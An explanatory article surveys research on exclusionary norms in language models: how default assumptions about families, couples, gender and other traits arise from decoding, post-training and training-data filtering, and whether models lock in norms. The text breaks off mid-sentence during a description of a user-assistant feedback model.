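# Exclusionary norms in language models

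## What DeepMind's researchers meant by exclusionary norms

A language model is a program that writes by predicting text, and the text it learned from contains many of the assumptions people make about one another. An exclusionary norm is a social norm or category, expressed in language, that leaves out or denies people who do not fit it. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave this name to one of the risks they saw in such models.

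The researchers illustrate the risk with a short invented exchange. A user asks what a family is, and the model replies that it is a man and a woman who get married and have children. The reply is polite and fits many families, but it leaves out single parents, same-sex couples, unmarried parents and couples without children.

Their report sorts 21 risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards; misinformation; malicious use; harms from human-computer interaction; and harms related to automation, access and the environment. Exclusionary norms belong to the first area, along with stereotypes, toxic language and worse performance for some groups. The researchers finished writing in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and the cause they proposed for the problem is dated.

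### How a model arrives at an answer

Training starts with pretraining on a very large collection of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. Over enough text, the probabilities come to reflect the patterns in the collection. If most sentences that define a family go on to mention a married couple, the model will also give most of its probability to continuations that mention one.

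Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes the usual stages. Developers train the model on sample answers, then on pairs of a better and a worse answer, and often finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check. The model still produces a set of probabilities, but training has changed them.

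Neither stage produces text. A separate step, decoding, picks words from the probabilities. Plain sampling draws each word at random, in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding, also called argmax, always takes the most probable word. Most practical settings lie between these two, and *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes the common ones. Temperature is a number by which the software divides the model's raw scores before converting them to probabilities. A value below 1 shifts weight toward words that were already likely. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words, and top-p sampling keeps the most probable words until their combined probability reaches p.

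### From norms in language to people left out

Weidinger and colleagues start by observing that people express social categories and norms whenever they use language. A model that faithfully captures the patterns of language must also capture those norms, so the researchers hold that no such model is value-neutral. Norms also exclude people who do not fit them. For example, defining a family as a married man and woman with a child related to them by blood means that other households do not count as families, even unusual ones. The people excluded mostly belong to groups with a long history of marginalisation, so the exclusion adds to discrimination that already exists.

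Language often implies these norms without stating them. The report takes two examples from a 2021 critique of large language models by Bender and colleagues. The phrase "women doctors" suggests that doctors are men by default, and "both genders" excludes non-binary people.

The researchers expect two kinds of harm. Representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group or from omitting it. Allocational harm comes from an unfair distribution of resources or opportunities. If a housing office screened applications with a model that used the narrow definition of a family, it might turn away a widowed father, which would be allocational harm. If the man's daughter encountered the same definition in a homework helper, the harm would be representational. The researchers also describe a "psychological tax", the extra burden on people who do not fit a norm or are trying to change it.

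A stereotype differs from an exclusionary norm because it attaches a trait to a group. When Abid and colleagues gave GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI, the opening "Two Muslims walked into a", the model continued with a shooting at a cartoon contest in Texas. The story includes Muslims but portrays them as violent. Toxic language insults or threatens people, as when a model replies with slurs to someone asking what to do tomorrow. Poorer performance means that a model works less well for some users. The report gives the hypothetical example of a model that explains in English that dolphins are mammals but replies that it does not know when asked the same question in Czech.

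A system with an exclusionary norm, by contrast, marginalises a group "by denying it as a valid category". Better training might fix a face recognition tool that misjudges the gender of trans women more often than that of other women. But if the tool's only labels are male and female, it has no correct answer for a non-binary person, however accurate it becomes.

In the later paper *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) describe something similar, which they call erasure. They define it as language that presents a social hierarchy as simpler, or the groups in it as more alike, than they really are. Their example is a flat statement that bisexuality is not real. The family definition is less explicit because it excludes by omission. Corvi and colleagues warn that erasure is hard to identify because it so often consists of something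 missing. They also separate what a system does from its effects in the world, such as changes in what readers believe or how they feel. A test that looks only at outputs can detect what a system does but provides little information about those effects.

### Greedy decoding as the proposed cause

A faithful model of human writing would reproduce the norm, but it would also reproduce everything else people write about families, including plenty about stepfathers and about grandmothers raising children. DeepMind's argument, as told so far, is missing a step that turns this mixture into one answer.

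The 2021 report offers a candidate. Developers commonly use greedy decoding, it suggests, and this may be why the single most probable view becomes entrenched wherever the model is in use. Suppose a model divides its probability among three kinds of family, 70, 20 and 10 percent. (A real model chooses word by word, so each kind of family stands here for a whole answer.)

| Decoding | Married couple with children | Single parent with children | Couple without children |
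|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Dividing the scores by 0.5 has the same effect as squaring the probabilities and rescaling them. The squares are 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.54, and the first is about 91 percent of that. Greedy decoding distorts the shares most when they are nearly equal, turning 34, 33 and 33 percent into 100, 0 and 0.

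The idea comes from Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*. Twitter's software cropped image previews around the single point it scored as most likely to draw the eye. In a group photograph, several faces may score almost the same, yet everyone who scrolls past sees the same one. Yee and colleagues called this "argmax bias" and extended it to machine learning in general, arguing that people who only ever see one output may take it for the truth. They presented this as a theory that user studies could test and left measurement to later work. Weidinger and colleagues applied the idea to language with the qualifier "may", which was about as strong a claim as the untested theory could support.

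Greedy decoding cannot be the whole explanation for the assistants people use today. The 2021 report's own appendix says that it "often performs poorly in practice" and that methods with a little randomness do better. Current products use such methods. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* advises leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 reject any request that changes the temperature, top-p or top-k setting, so developers cannot switch them to greedy decoding.

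If an assistant samples its answers and still describes the same family nearly every time, its probabilities must already heavily favor that family. Post-training is a plausible cause. Karouzos and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, drawing 16 answers to each prompt at temperature 0.6. They scored how far apart the answers were in meaning, with 0 for identical. The score fell from 0.32 for the pretrained model to 0.12 for the finished version that reasons before it answers, and to 0.11 for the one that answers directly. Variety of wording held steady or rose, so the finished models were expressing similar meanings in many different words. On PRISM, a set of prompts the study used to test for a plurality of values, the reasoning version lost 78 percent of the original diversity. Turning off the reasoning restored almost none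 of the diversity lost across the tasks, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is used cannot repair the loss on their own. They did not check which people the answers left out, so the link to exclusionary norms is an inference, though a natural one.

Sampling would not fix the family example anyway, because each user sees only one answer. At the shares above, three in ten users would read about another kind of family, but if that answer were also phrased as a definition ("a family is a single parent with children"), it would be just as narrow. A better answer would say that families vary, but sampling will rarely produce it if the model gives it almost no probability.

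More randomness can also make a model's text more negative. Dhamala and colleagues found this when they ran two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, on prompts that named groups by gender, race, religion or sexual orientation. The gap between groups narrowed, but largely because portrayals of the better-treated group got worse faster. As the temperature went up, the share of GPT-2's texts with a negative view of their subject rose from 15.6 to 28.1 percent for women and from 26.6 to 32.9 percent for men. The study measured how models describe groups named in the prompt, not whom they leave out when the prompt names nobody.

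### What the researchers had observed

The 2021 report labels exclusionary norms an "observed risk" and calls the problem well documented, but its appendix of evidence for each risk lists only one source for this one, a 2020 paper by Cao and Daumé III on coreference tools. These programs work out which words in a text refer to the same person, and they typically assume two genders, so "Max" must be "he" or "she" and cannot be "they". The tools do deny a category, but they are a different kind of software from language models. The main text adds a 2018 study by Keyes, which found the same assumption in face recognition.

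The report also overstates the image-cropping work it cites. According to the report, the cropping tool emphasised women's bodies instead of their heads, but this was a complaint from Twitter users that Yee and colleagues set out to test. They took 100 images of men and 100 of women, chosen because they were likely to show the whole body, and found at most 3 in each group where the crop was not on the head. For both men and women, the usual reason was a number on a sports jersey or a badge. They did find that the software favoured the woman about 64 percent of the time when they paired a white woman with a Black man, but that bias is not the denial of a category.

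The one remaining finding about a language model comes from Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021). *Calibrate Before Use* showed that GPT-3 tends to give answers that are common in its training text, which they called common token bias. On a test of factual recall, it often answered "America" when the correct answer was a rarer name. On a test that sorted texts into 14 equally frequent topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". This resembles an exclusionary norm because in both cases what is common displaces what is rare. But these errors can be checked against a right answer, and they have nothing to do with how a model treats social groups.

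The same study also casts doubt on greedy decoding as the cause. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 an empty input such as "N/A", measured which answers it favored, and adjusted the probabilities to correct for that bias. They used greedy decoding throughout, but the largest model's accuracy on the recall test, with no examples in the prompt, still rose from 23.5 to 30.1 percent, which suggests that much of the problem lay in the probabilities themselves.

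A year later the DeepMind team published a shorter conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022). It keeps the narrow definition of a family as its example but drops the greedy-decoding explanation. It adds mitigations, including training on chosen answers to sensitive questions and ways to keep a model up to date, and repeats an earlier warning that a model could fix one period's norms in place as a "frozen moment". The paper classes the risk as "observed", meaning that researchers have already found evidence of it in language models. The evidence it gives is weaker than in the first version, because the main text now relies on common token bias alone and the coreference tools appear only in a footnote. Neither version's section on exclusionary norms reports a test of how any model describes a family, so in 2022 the risk was still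 a prediction, though a well-argued one.

In the 2021 report, Weidinger and colleagues describe a possible trade-off, which they leave unresolved. A model that reads the name "Ludwig" can infer that it refers to a human, a man and a Westerner. This guess is often correct and can be useful, for instance when translating into a language that marks gender, but it excludes any Ludwig who doesn't fit it.

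The problem is harder to avoid in some tasks than in others. A model answering a question about families can mention several kinds, which makes the answer only slightly longer. But a model continuing a story about Ludwig will soon need a pronoun, and the one it picks is its default, meaning what it assumes or produces when the prompt leaves a trait unspecified.

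## Tests of what models assume when nobody specifies

Researchers find a model's default by giving it a task that leaves some trait unspecified, running it many times and counting the results. Couples suit this method because a story about two partners usually reveals whether they are a man and a woman. Three studies have looked at couples for signs of heteronormativity, which means treating different-sex couples and the families built on them as the norm.

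### Couples in dialogues and stories

The most tightly controlled tests keep a conversation fixed and change only the speakers' names. Sancheti, An and Rudinger (2024) did this in *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction*, using 327 dialogues from film scripts, each between a man and a woman. They asked two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and a small Mistral model to pick the speakers' relationship from 13 types. They counted lovers, spouses and courting couples as romantic. For the gender test, they kept the 271 dialogues without words that gave away a speaker's gender, such as "sir" or "ma'am", and inserted pairs of names that ranged from almost always male to almost always female.

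The measure was recall, the share of romantic dialogues that the model labelled romantic. Recall fell in all three models when the two names shared a gender, and in the smaller Llama 2 it fell most when both names were men's. When that model predicted a romance, it was right roughly 80 percent of the time regardless of the names, so same-gender names mainly made it less likely to predict one.

To check whether recall dropped because lines written for a woman sound odd under a man's name, the researchers gave the woman's lines to a man and the man's to a woman. Recall hardly changed with this swap, so a mismatch between name and speech does not explain the drop. The test set contains no romantic dialogue between characters of the same gender, so the swap does not show whether two men in love would talk the way these couples do.

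When the researchers named one speaker and called the other "X", women's names produced higher recall than men's. The model may associate women's names with romance, which could explain why pairs of men did worst. But that association alone would not explain why pairs of women did worse than mixed pairs, since pairs of women should then have done best.

For *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) collected 500,000 stories from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 between August and November 2023, running 100 prompts a thousand times on each model. Eight of the prompts asked for a very short story about two American romantic partners on an equal footing, for example on a date. The researchers inferred each character's gender from pronouns, titles and words such as "husband".

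Fewer than 3 percent of the couples were anything other than a man and a woman. The researchers compared this with a 2021 Census Bureau survey, which on their adjusted figures puts gay and lesbian people at 3.5 percent of adults and non-binary people at 1.7 percent. Across models, pairs of women appeared at a median of 0.28 times the expected rate, and pairs of non-binary people at 0.04 times. In the stories with a single lead or two equal characters, non-binary characters stayed below 0.5 percent in every model except ChatGPT 3.5, where they reached 3.9 percent in stories about students, more than twice the population figure.

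Counting pronouns cannot identify a trans man whom the story calls "he", or a bisexual woman with a husband. A word search suggests that such characters were also rare. Among half a million stories, Shieh and colleagues found nine that described someone as "gay", three as "transgender", and none as "lesbian" or "bisexual". All three transgender characters had lost their homes after coming out.

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, used a smaller sample to test what it takes to change a default. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, for a brief, realistic love story about a nurse, and in some versions also supplied the opening words for the model to continue. For each version, the model generated 200 stories by sampling and one by greedy decoding. Three other models judged every story. The scores below average their verdicts, and a score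 of 1 means every verdict was yes.

| Opening words | Nurse is a man | Nurse is a woman | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | 0.726 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.033 |
| The same, plus "his partner" | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 |
| The same, plus "her partner" | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 |
| The same, plus "their partner" | 0.035 | 0.791 | 0.899 | 0.007 |

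When no opening was supplied, no judge saw a same-sex couple in any of the 201 stories. Of these, 200 were sampled at temperature 1.0, so greedy decoding cannot explain the result. Claude 3.5 Haiku could write same-sex couples, but it needed a cue. An opening with "his partner" raised the score to 0.199. Even with that cue, the model sometimes wrote a different-sex couple. One story begins with the nurse and "his partner", but the nurse turns out to be Sarah, and "his" refers to her husband Marcus.

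Rios-Sialer reads the jump as a hidden association between male nurses and gay relationships. The word "partner" alone cannot explain the jump, because "her partner" had almost no effect. But all five versions are about a nurse, so the same jump might happen with a male plumber and "his partner".

### Whether the defaults only mirror frequency

Most couples are a man and a woman, so these models may just be matching how common such couples are. The nurse stories can be used to check this. If a share *s* of couples is same-sex, and a model writes same-sex couples at that rate, the chance of finding none in 200 independent stories is (1 − *s*)²⁰⁰.

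The answer depends heavily on which couples are used to calculate *s*. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Same-Sex Couples Made Up 1.7% of All Coupled Households* (2023) covers couples who lived together in 2020, and its breakdown implies a share of about 6 percent among those who were unmarried. Westrick-Payne and Manning's *Married Same-Sex and Different-Sex Couples* (2026) gives 1.4 percent for married couples in 2024.

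| American couples used for comparison | Same-sex share | Chance of none in 200 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Married, 2024 | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| All living together, 2020 | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Unmarried and living together, 2020 | about 6% | under 0.01% |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *More Female Than Male Same-Sex Couple Households in the United States* (2026) gives a lower figure of 1.0 percent for 2024. That is a share of all households, including those without couples, so it is the wrong figure to use here.

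The first two rows are suggestive at best. Researchers usually rule out luck only when the probability of getting such a result by chance is below 5 percent, and only one of the two rows meets that threshold. The third row is much stronger evidence. It may also be the fairest comparison for stories about people falling in love, although no census counts couples who have just met.

The results for the nurse's gender are clearer. Women make up 87.9 percent of American nurses, according to federal figures that Shieh and colleagues reproduce. Judging by the scores, about 150 of the stories with no set opening made the nurse's gender clear, and about three of those nurses were men. At the national rate, about 18 would have been men.

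The larger story collection includes 40,000 stories about equal romantic partners, so its result is also unlikely to be due to chance. Its population baseline is less reliable. Shieh and colleagues took survey answers about individual orientation, excluded bisexual people because pronouns cannot identify them, and split the gay and lesbian share equally between pairs of men and pairs of women. That gives an expected 1.75 percent for pairs of women, so a ratio of 0.28 means they appeared in about 0.5 percent of stories. If women make up half of the same-sex couples living together, the household figure would predict about 0.85 percent, which still leaves a shortfall, though a smaller one.

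So the defaults probably exaggerate how common the majority case is. About three or four in every 200 American couples are same-sex, but a model that always assumes the most common case would show none.

The objection has more force against the name test. Two men who talk in a film are usually friends, colleagues or enemies, so a model that takes names into account will often guess better. The same trade-off arises with "Ludwig", whose name suggests a Western man. But it counts against the models that they could read the dialogue, and that changing the names alone made them miss romances they otherwise recognised.

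### Adding a gender nobody gave

Cisnormativity means treating everyone as a man or a woman whose gender matches the sex assigned at birth. Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues at Apple built a test for it in *ProText* (2026). They paid 100 people to write 640 short English texts, each about someone identified by a name, job, title or family role. The texts used "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun for that person. In April 2025 the researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite every text, once as journalism and once as comedy.

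The models changed the person's gender in under 5 percent of rewrites when the original said "he" or "she". When the original said "they" or used no pronoun, the models commonly added a gender that followed stereotypes, so nurses became "she" and doctors became "he". Neutral terms such as "healthcare worker" more often became "he".

Replacing "they" with a gendered pronoun is worse than guessing "he" in a text with no pronoun, because it overrides the writer's choice. One text called a Mrs. Thompson "they" throughout, and GPT-4o changed this to "she" everywhere except inside a quotation. A writer may use "they" without meaning that someone is non-binary, but the rewrite removes the possibility of reading it that way.

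The models also made assumptions about the writers. One text announced a wedding to Kelsey, whom the writer couldn't wait to call "my wife". Gemini's version has Kelsey making "an honest man" of the writer, although the writer had never mentioned being a man. GPT-4o avoided this in a similar announcement, reporting that a local resident had shared "their engagement to Joselyn". Errors about anyone other than the main person, together with other mishandling of neutral language, affected 2.2 percent of the data.

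*Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) bases its test on gender performativity theory, which holds that language helps to create gender categories. Most of the 16 models tested associated "man" and "woman" with sex characteristics, and the larger ones did so more strongly. Some models rated random nouns for objects as more likely descriptions of a person than "nonbinary".

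Models do not always assume a gender when none is specified. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories, cites work by Gillespie in which leading models from Microsoft and OpenAI often avoided giving an ambiguous character any gender. Gillespie suspected that the companies had intervened deliberately. This suggests that defaults can change, at least in the cases developers think to check. The ProText results are consistent with that reading, since the models made the fewest errors with occupation words, which existing gender-bias tests use most.

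### Newer models

The newest model in the couple tests is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which came out in 2024, so the tests don't show how models from 2026 portray couples. None of the tests included a direct question about what a family is, although DeepMind's researchers started from that example.

Studies of other traits have tested more recent models. In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 write 594 stories about everyday matters such as debt, making friends and online banking. A third of the prompts asked for a story for "a person" of no stated age. Those stories mostly featured younger adults, and middle-aged leads were largely absent. Models from late 2025 therefore still have narrow defaults for at least one trait, age.

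*Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) examines what happens when a prompt does name an identity. Its current version covers four models, including a 2026 model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 was told to play either a "cis man" or a "gay man" and asked about holiday plans. As the cis man, it talked about a small gathering at his parents' home. As the gay man, it complained that his family didn't understand him and that an aunt had asked if his boyfriend was "just a friend". Either answer is plausible on its own, but across thousands of conversations about work, housing and health, the models kept steering queer characters toward their identity, while "a man" or "a person" discussed the matter at hand. This failing differs from leaving people out, but it rests on the same idea of who counts as ordinary.

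### Asking a model and watching it write

A model's answer to a question about a group can differ from what it writes when the group never comes up. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) measured both in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*. They surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. They put the same questions to eight models, including GPT-5.1, and then asked the models for film scripts, podcasts and other media featuring a person described only by nationality, such as "a Kenyan person", in each role.

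Asked directly, the models did well. For the five general-purpose ones, the average correlation with the local survey was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. The scripts told another story. Men accounted for about 44 percent of the roles in the direct answers and 66 percent in the generated media, moving toward the 75 percent or so that other researchers have counted in film and television. (The 44 percent comes from converting a five-point scale, so the comparison is rough.)

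Part of such a gap could be harmless. A model can answer a question about engineers with "mostly men", but a script needs a particular engineer, and a model that always picks the likelier gender will make every engineer a man. Kazemi and colleagues also used a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely choices. But exaggeration can't explain the whole gap, because it should push each role further in the direction of the model's direct answers, and for cooks the direction reversed. The models' direct answers implied that 16 percent of cooks were men, but 79 percent of the cooks in their scripts were men.

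The language of the prompt also mattered. For the three countries outside the United States, English prompts produced small shifts that could be due to chance. Hausa prompts produced no shift, but shifts were about twice as large in Swahili as in English and four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba, so an audit only in English would have missed most of the problem.

Not all story tests skew male. Shieh and colleagues found slightly more women than men overall. Kazemi and colleagues acknowledge other studies in which women outnumbered men, and attribute the difference to the roles, nationalities and languages in their own prompts and to how each study identifies gender. The gender split in one kind of story is therefore a poor guide to the split in another.

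A good answer to "what is a family?" is weak evidence that a model has no exclusionary norms, because the model could list every kind of household when asked and still put a husband and wife in nearly every story. None of the studies here tested the same model both ways on couples, so we don't know how often this happens.

### Whose idea of a family

Most of these comparisons use American figures, so even a model that matched them perfectly would be a poor match for much of the world. In 2024 Tao and colleagues compared five GPT models with people in over a hundred countries and territories, using ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The questions cover topics such as trust, religion, respect for authority, and whether homosexuality and abortion are ever justifiable. By default, all five models gave answers closest to those of people in English-speaking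 and Protestant European countries. The models are old now, but the method shows how default answers can be liberal and still reflect the values of only a small part of the world.

A model could define a family as a single parent or a couple, married or not, of any gender, with or without children. This would correct the definition in DeepMind's example, but it would still exclude a household of grandparents, brothers, their wives and many cousins, or a man with two wives. People in these families would be excluded in the same sense that DeepMind's researchers described.

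A user who disapproves of same-sex couples has a different complaint from one whose kind of family is missing from the model's definition. Including same-sex couples contradicts the first user's values but does not deny that their own family exists. Adding the missing kind of family would do little harm. Adopting the local majority's view could also fix that omission, but it would exclude gay people in that country, who may have few other places to see themselves described.

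Kazemi and colleagues face the same difficulty with gender roles. A model that follows the local survey will repeat patterns that people there may be trying to change, and a model that aims for balance imposes its developers' values. The researchers leave the choice to deployers, policymakers and the affected communities because it can't be settled by measurement.

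## Training data, and whether models hold norms in place

A model gets its first defaults from pretraining text, and developers choose that text. Most large collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that contains pornography, hate speech and repeated legal notices along with ordinary writing, so developers filter the pages before training. If a filter removes more writing by or about one group than another, the model starts with a narrower picture of people than the web offers.

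### What filters remove

The simplest filter is a word blocklist, which discards every page that contains a listed word, whatever the word means in context. If "sex" is on the list, the filter discards a clinic's advice page along with pornography.

A quality classifier scores web pages by how closely they resemble examples of good writing. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained one to distinguish writing the company considered good, such as Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit, from a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier learned which words set the two apart and used them to score other pages. Pages with low scores were likely to be left out of the training data.

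*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines the blocklist used to filter C4, a collection of web pages that Google built from an April 2019 crawl and used to train its T5 model. The list was first made to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. It cut C4 from 395 million pages to 365 million. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31 percent fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, law and politics.

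Among pages mentioning any of 22 sets of identity terms, those with words for sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. When Dodge and colleagues read a small sample, 22 percent of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. So the list mostly removed what its makers intended. But some of the harmless pages were about same-sex marriage and dating, subjects where writing tends to present a gay couple simply as a couple.

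The list also removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2 percent in White-aligned English. These figures are rough, because a classifier built on tweets assigned the dialects. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to check C4 texts that the same classifier had labelled as that dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and in only 23 percent of those labelled with the most confidence. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Deas and colleagues also tested 16 newer filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than mainstream white English, though this comparison used the same classifier.

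The GPT-3 filter had subtler biases. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt it for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. Across 968 schools, articles scored higher if the school was larger, or if its area was more urban or had better-educated residents or more expensive homes. Each effect was small. For example, doubling local home values raised the average score by 1 percentage point.

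The filter scored opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election roughly 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, which would count against people describing their own families. Reliable and unreliable news sites received similar scores, so the filter did not favor accuracy.

### Newer audits

Developers have become less open about their filters since those two studies. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and listed those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 among the ones that did not mention how developers filtered harmful text. They also tested seven published filtering methods on web pages from August 2024, counting how many mentions of people with Wikipedia pages each method removed. The table shows four of the seven. "Post-colonial" covers people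 from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier modelled on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

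The filters aimed at harmful text removed more mentions of women, and the quality filters removed more mentions of men. Pornography partly explains the removal of women, since the most common occupation among the Western women in the removed sentences was pornographic actor. The quality filters also removed far more text overall, so a developer who used both kinds might lose more mentions of men than of women.

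A later audit is more relevant to cisnormativity because it included transgender people. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested four filters on sentences from the same 2024 crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the C4 word list flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender (not transgender) people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people, because it contains no vocabulary specific to trans people.

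The researchers also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen prompts and answers while an assistant is in use. All three flagged transgender mentions more often, with rates of 38.1 and 21.5 percent for Meta's Llama Guard. Filters could therefore remove a sentence about a trans person from the training data, and a guardrail could block a similar sentence when a user asks for one.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases where the systems disagreed, so the filters may do better on ordinary text.

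### From missing text to a model's defaults

None of these audits shows that a filter changed a model's norms. To test this, researchers would need to train two models that differ only in how their training data was filtered, then compare the couples and families each one writes about. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the effects on trained models to future work.

Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a question-answering model built on T5, which was trained on C4. In C4 paragraphs that mentioned "Jewish", 73.2 percent of the emotionally loaded words were positive, against 65.7 percent for "Arab". The model showed the same preference when it had to choose between people of different ethnicities. This match suggests that the text may have contributed to the bias, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not show causation.

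A rough calculation suggests that filtering is not the main cause of the missing same-sex couples. If 3 percent of couples in raw web text are same-sex, and a filter is as lopsided as the C4 list was on dialect, it would remove 42 percent of the text about those couples and 6.2 percent of the rest. The same-sex share would fall to about 1.9 percent. A model that matched this share would still write about four same-sex couples in 200 love stories, but Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote none. Something else must be exaggerating the majority case, and post-training is one candidate.

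*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of training data. The researchers compared small models trained on different mixes of text, measuring how well each predicted real sentences containing queer slang and how strongly each favoured anti-queer stereotypes. Models that stereotyped less tended to predict the slang worse. This may be because mixes with fewer hateful pages also contain less writing by gay people, but the mixes differed in other ways too. When the researchers trained a small model further on their slang collection, it stereotyped less, so adding text can change a model's behaviour.

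The kind of text matters as well as the amount. Deas and colleagues looked at texts in C4 that their annotators agreed had features of African American English. The annotators thought 51 percent of these texts were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in advertisements. A model trained on text like this could learn plenty about a group, but mostly from text that outsiders wrote.

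### The argument that models freeze norms

A model trained once does not reflect later changes in norms about families. DeepMind's researchers used the phrase "frozen moment" for this danger. The phrase comes from Donna Haraway, a theorist of science, who described technologies as partly frozen moments of the social interactions that produce them.

In a 2021 critique, Bender and colleagues used the term "value-lock" for the danger that language models hold older norms in place. They argued that social movements work partly by changing language, so the newest and most inclusive wording is rare in existing text. A model trained on that text repeats the older wording. They doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up.

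When a technology fixes the values of one time or community, making them harder to change, this is now usually called value lock-in. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe it as a process in which alternatives dwindle until they are marginal or gone. Citing Gabriel and Ghazavi, they add that institutions, as well as technology, can speed it up.

Language models are now unlikely to literally freeze norms at one moment, partly because companies replace models often. The chat records that Qiu and colleagues studied span only twelve months, yet they include three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4. Many assistants can also search the web, so they can report a marriage law that passed last week.

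But a new model still learns mostly from old text. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 92 percent of the pages in C4 dated from 2011 to 2019, and most of the rest were older. The collection therefore mixes pages from before and after June 2015, when same-sex marriage became legal throughout the United States. Unless developers give recent pages more weight, the older ones count just as much. Developers may also reuse their filters. The 2026 audit found that the C4 word list was still lopsided on pages collected five years after the originals.

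Web search helps most when a user asks about facts. An assistant asked for a love story about a nurse has no reason to look anything up, so the characters come from the model's own probabilities. Even when the assistant does search, the results affect only that conversation, not the model's weights.

Updating can even add to the problem, because new web pages include machine-written text. The site that contributed the most text to C4 was Google's patent search, which translates foreign patents automatically. As people write more with assistants, later models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. If those assistants also change what people write and believe, an old model's norms could persist after the model is no longer used.

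### Testing the loop

For the loop to occur, models must first influence people. In 2025 Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested this with 118 people from India and the United States, who completed writing tasks rooted in their own cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved the Indian participants toward Western styles, changing what they wrote about and how they wrote it. They also saved the Americans more time than the Indians. The experiment shows an effect on writing during the task, but a person can accept a suggested phrase without changing any belief.

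Other experiments have found changes in belief. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites one in which writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. In another, short conversations with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The effect may be a different size for an ordinary assistant that implicitly assumes a couple is a man and a woman, since neither experiment tested one.

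Qiu and colleagues studied the whole feedback loop between users and an assistant, starting with a mathematical model in which a group of users and one assistant try to estimate an unknown number. Each user takes noisy measurements, and the assistant combines everyone's current estimates and sends back the result. The users treat this result as independent evidence, although it already contains their own estimates. Everyone therefore counts the same measurements repeatedly and becomes too confident.

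The outcome depends on how much each side trusts the other. A trust of 1 means giving the other's estimate full weight, and 0 means ignoring it. With N participants, including the assistant, the group settles on a false answer when

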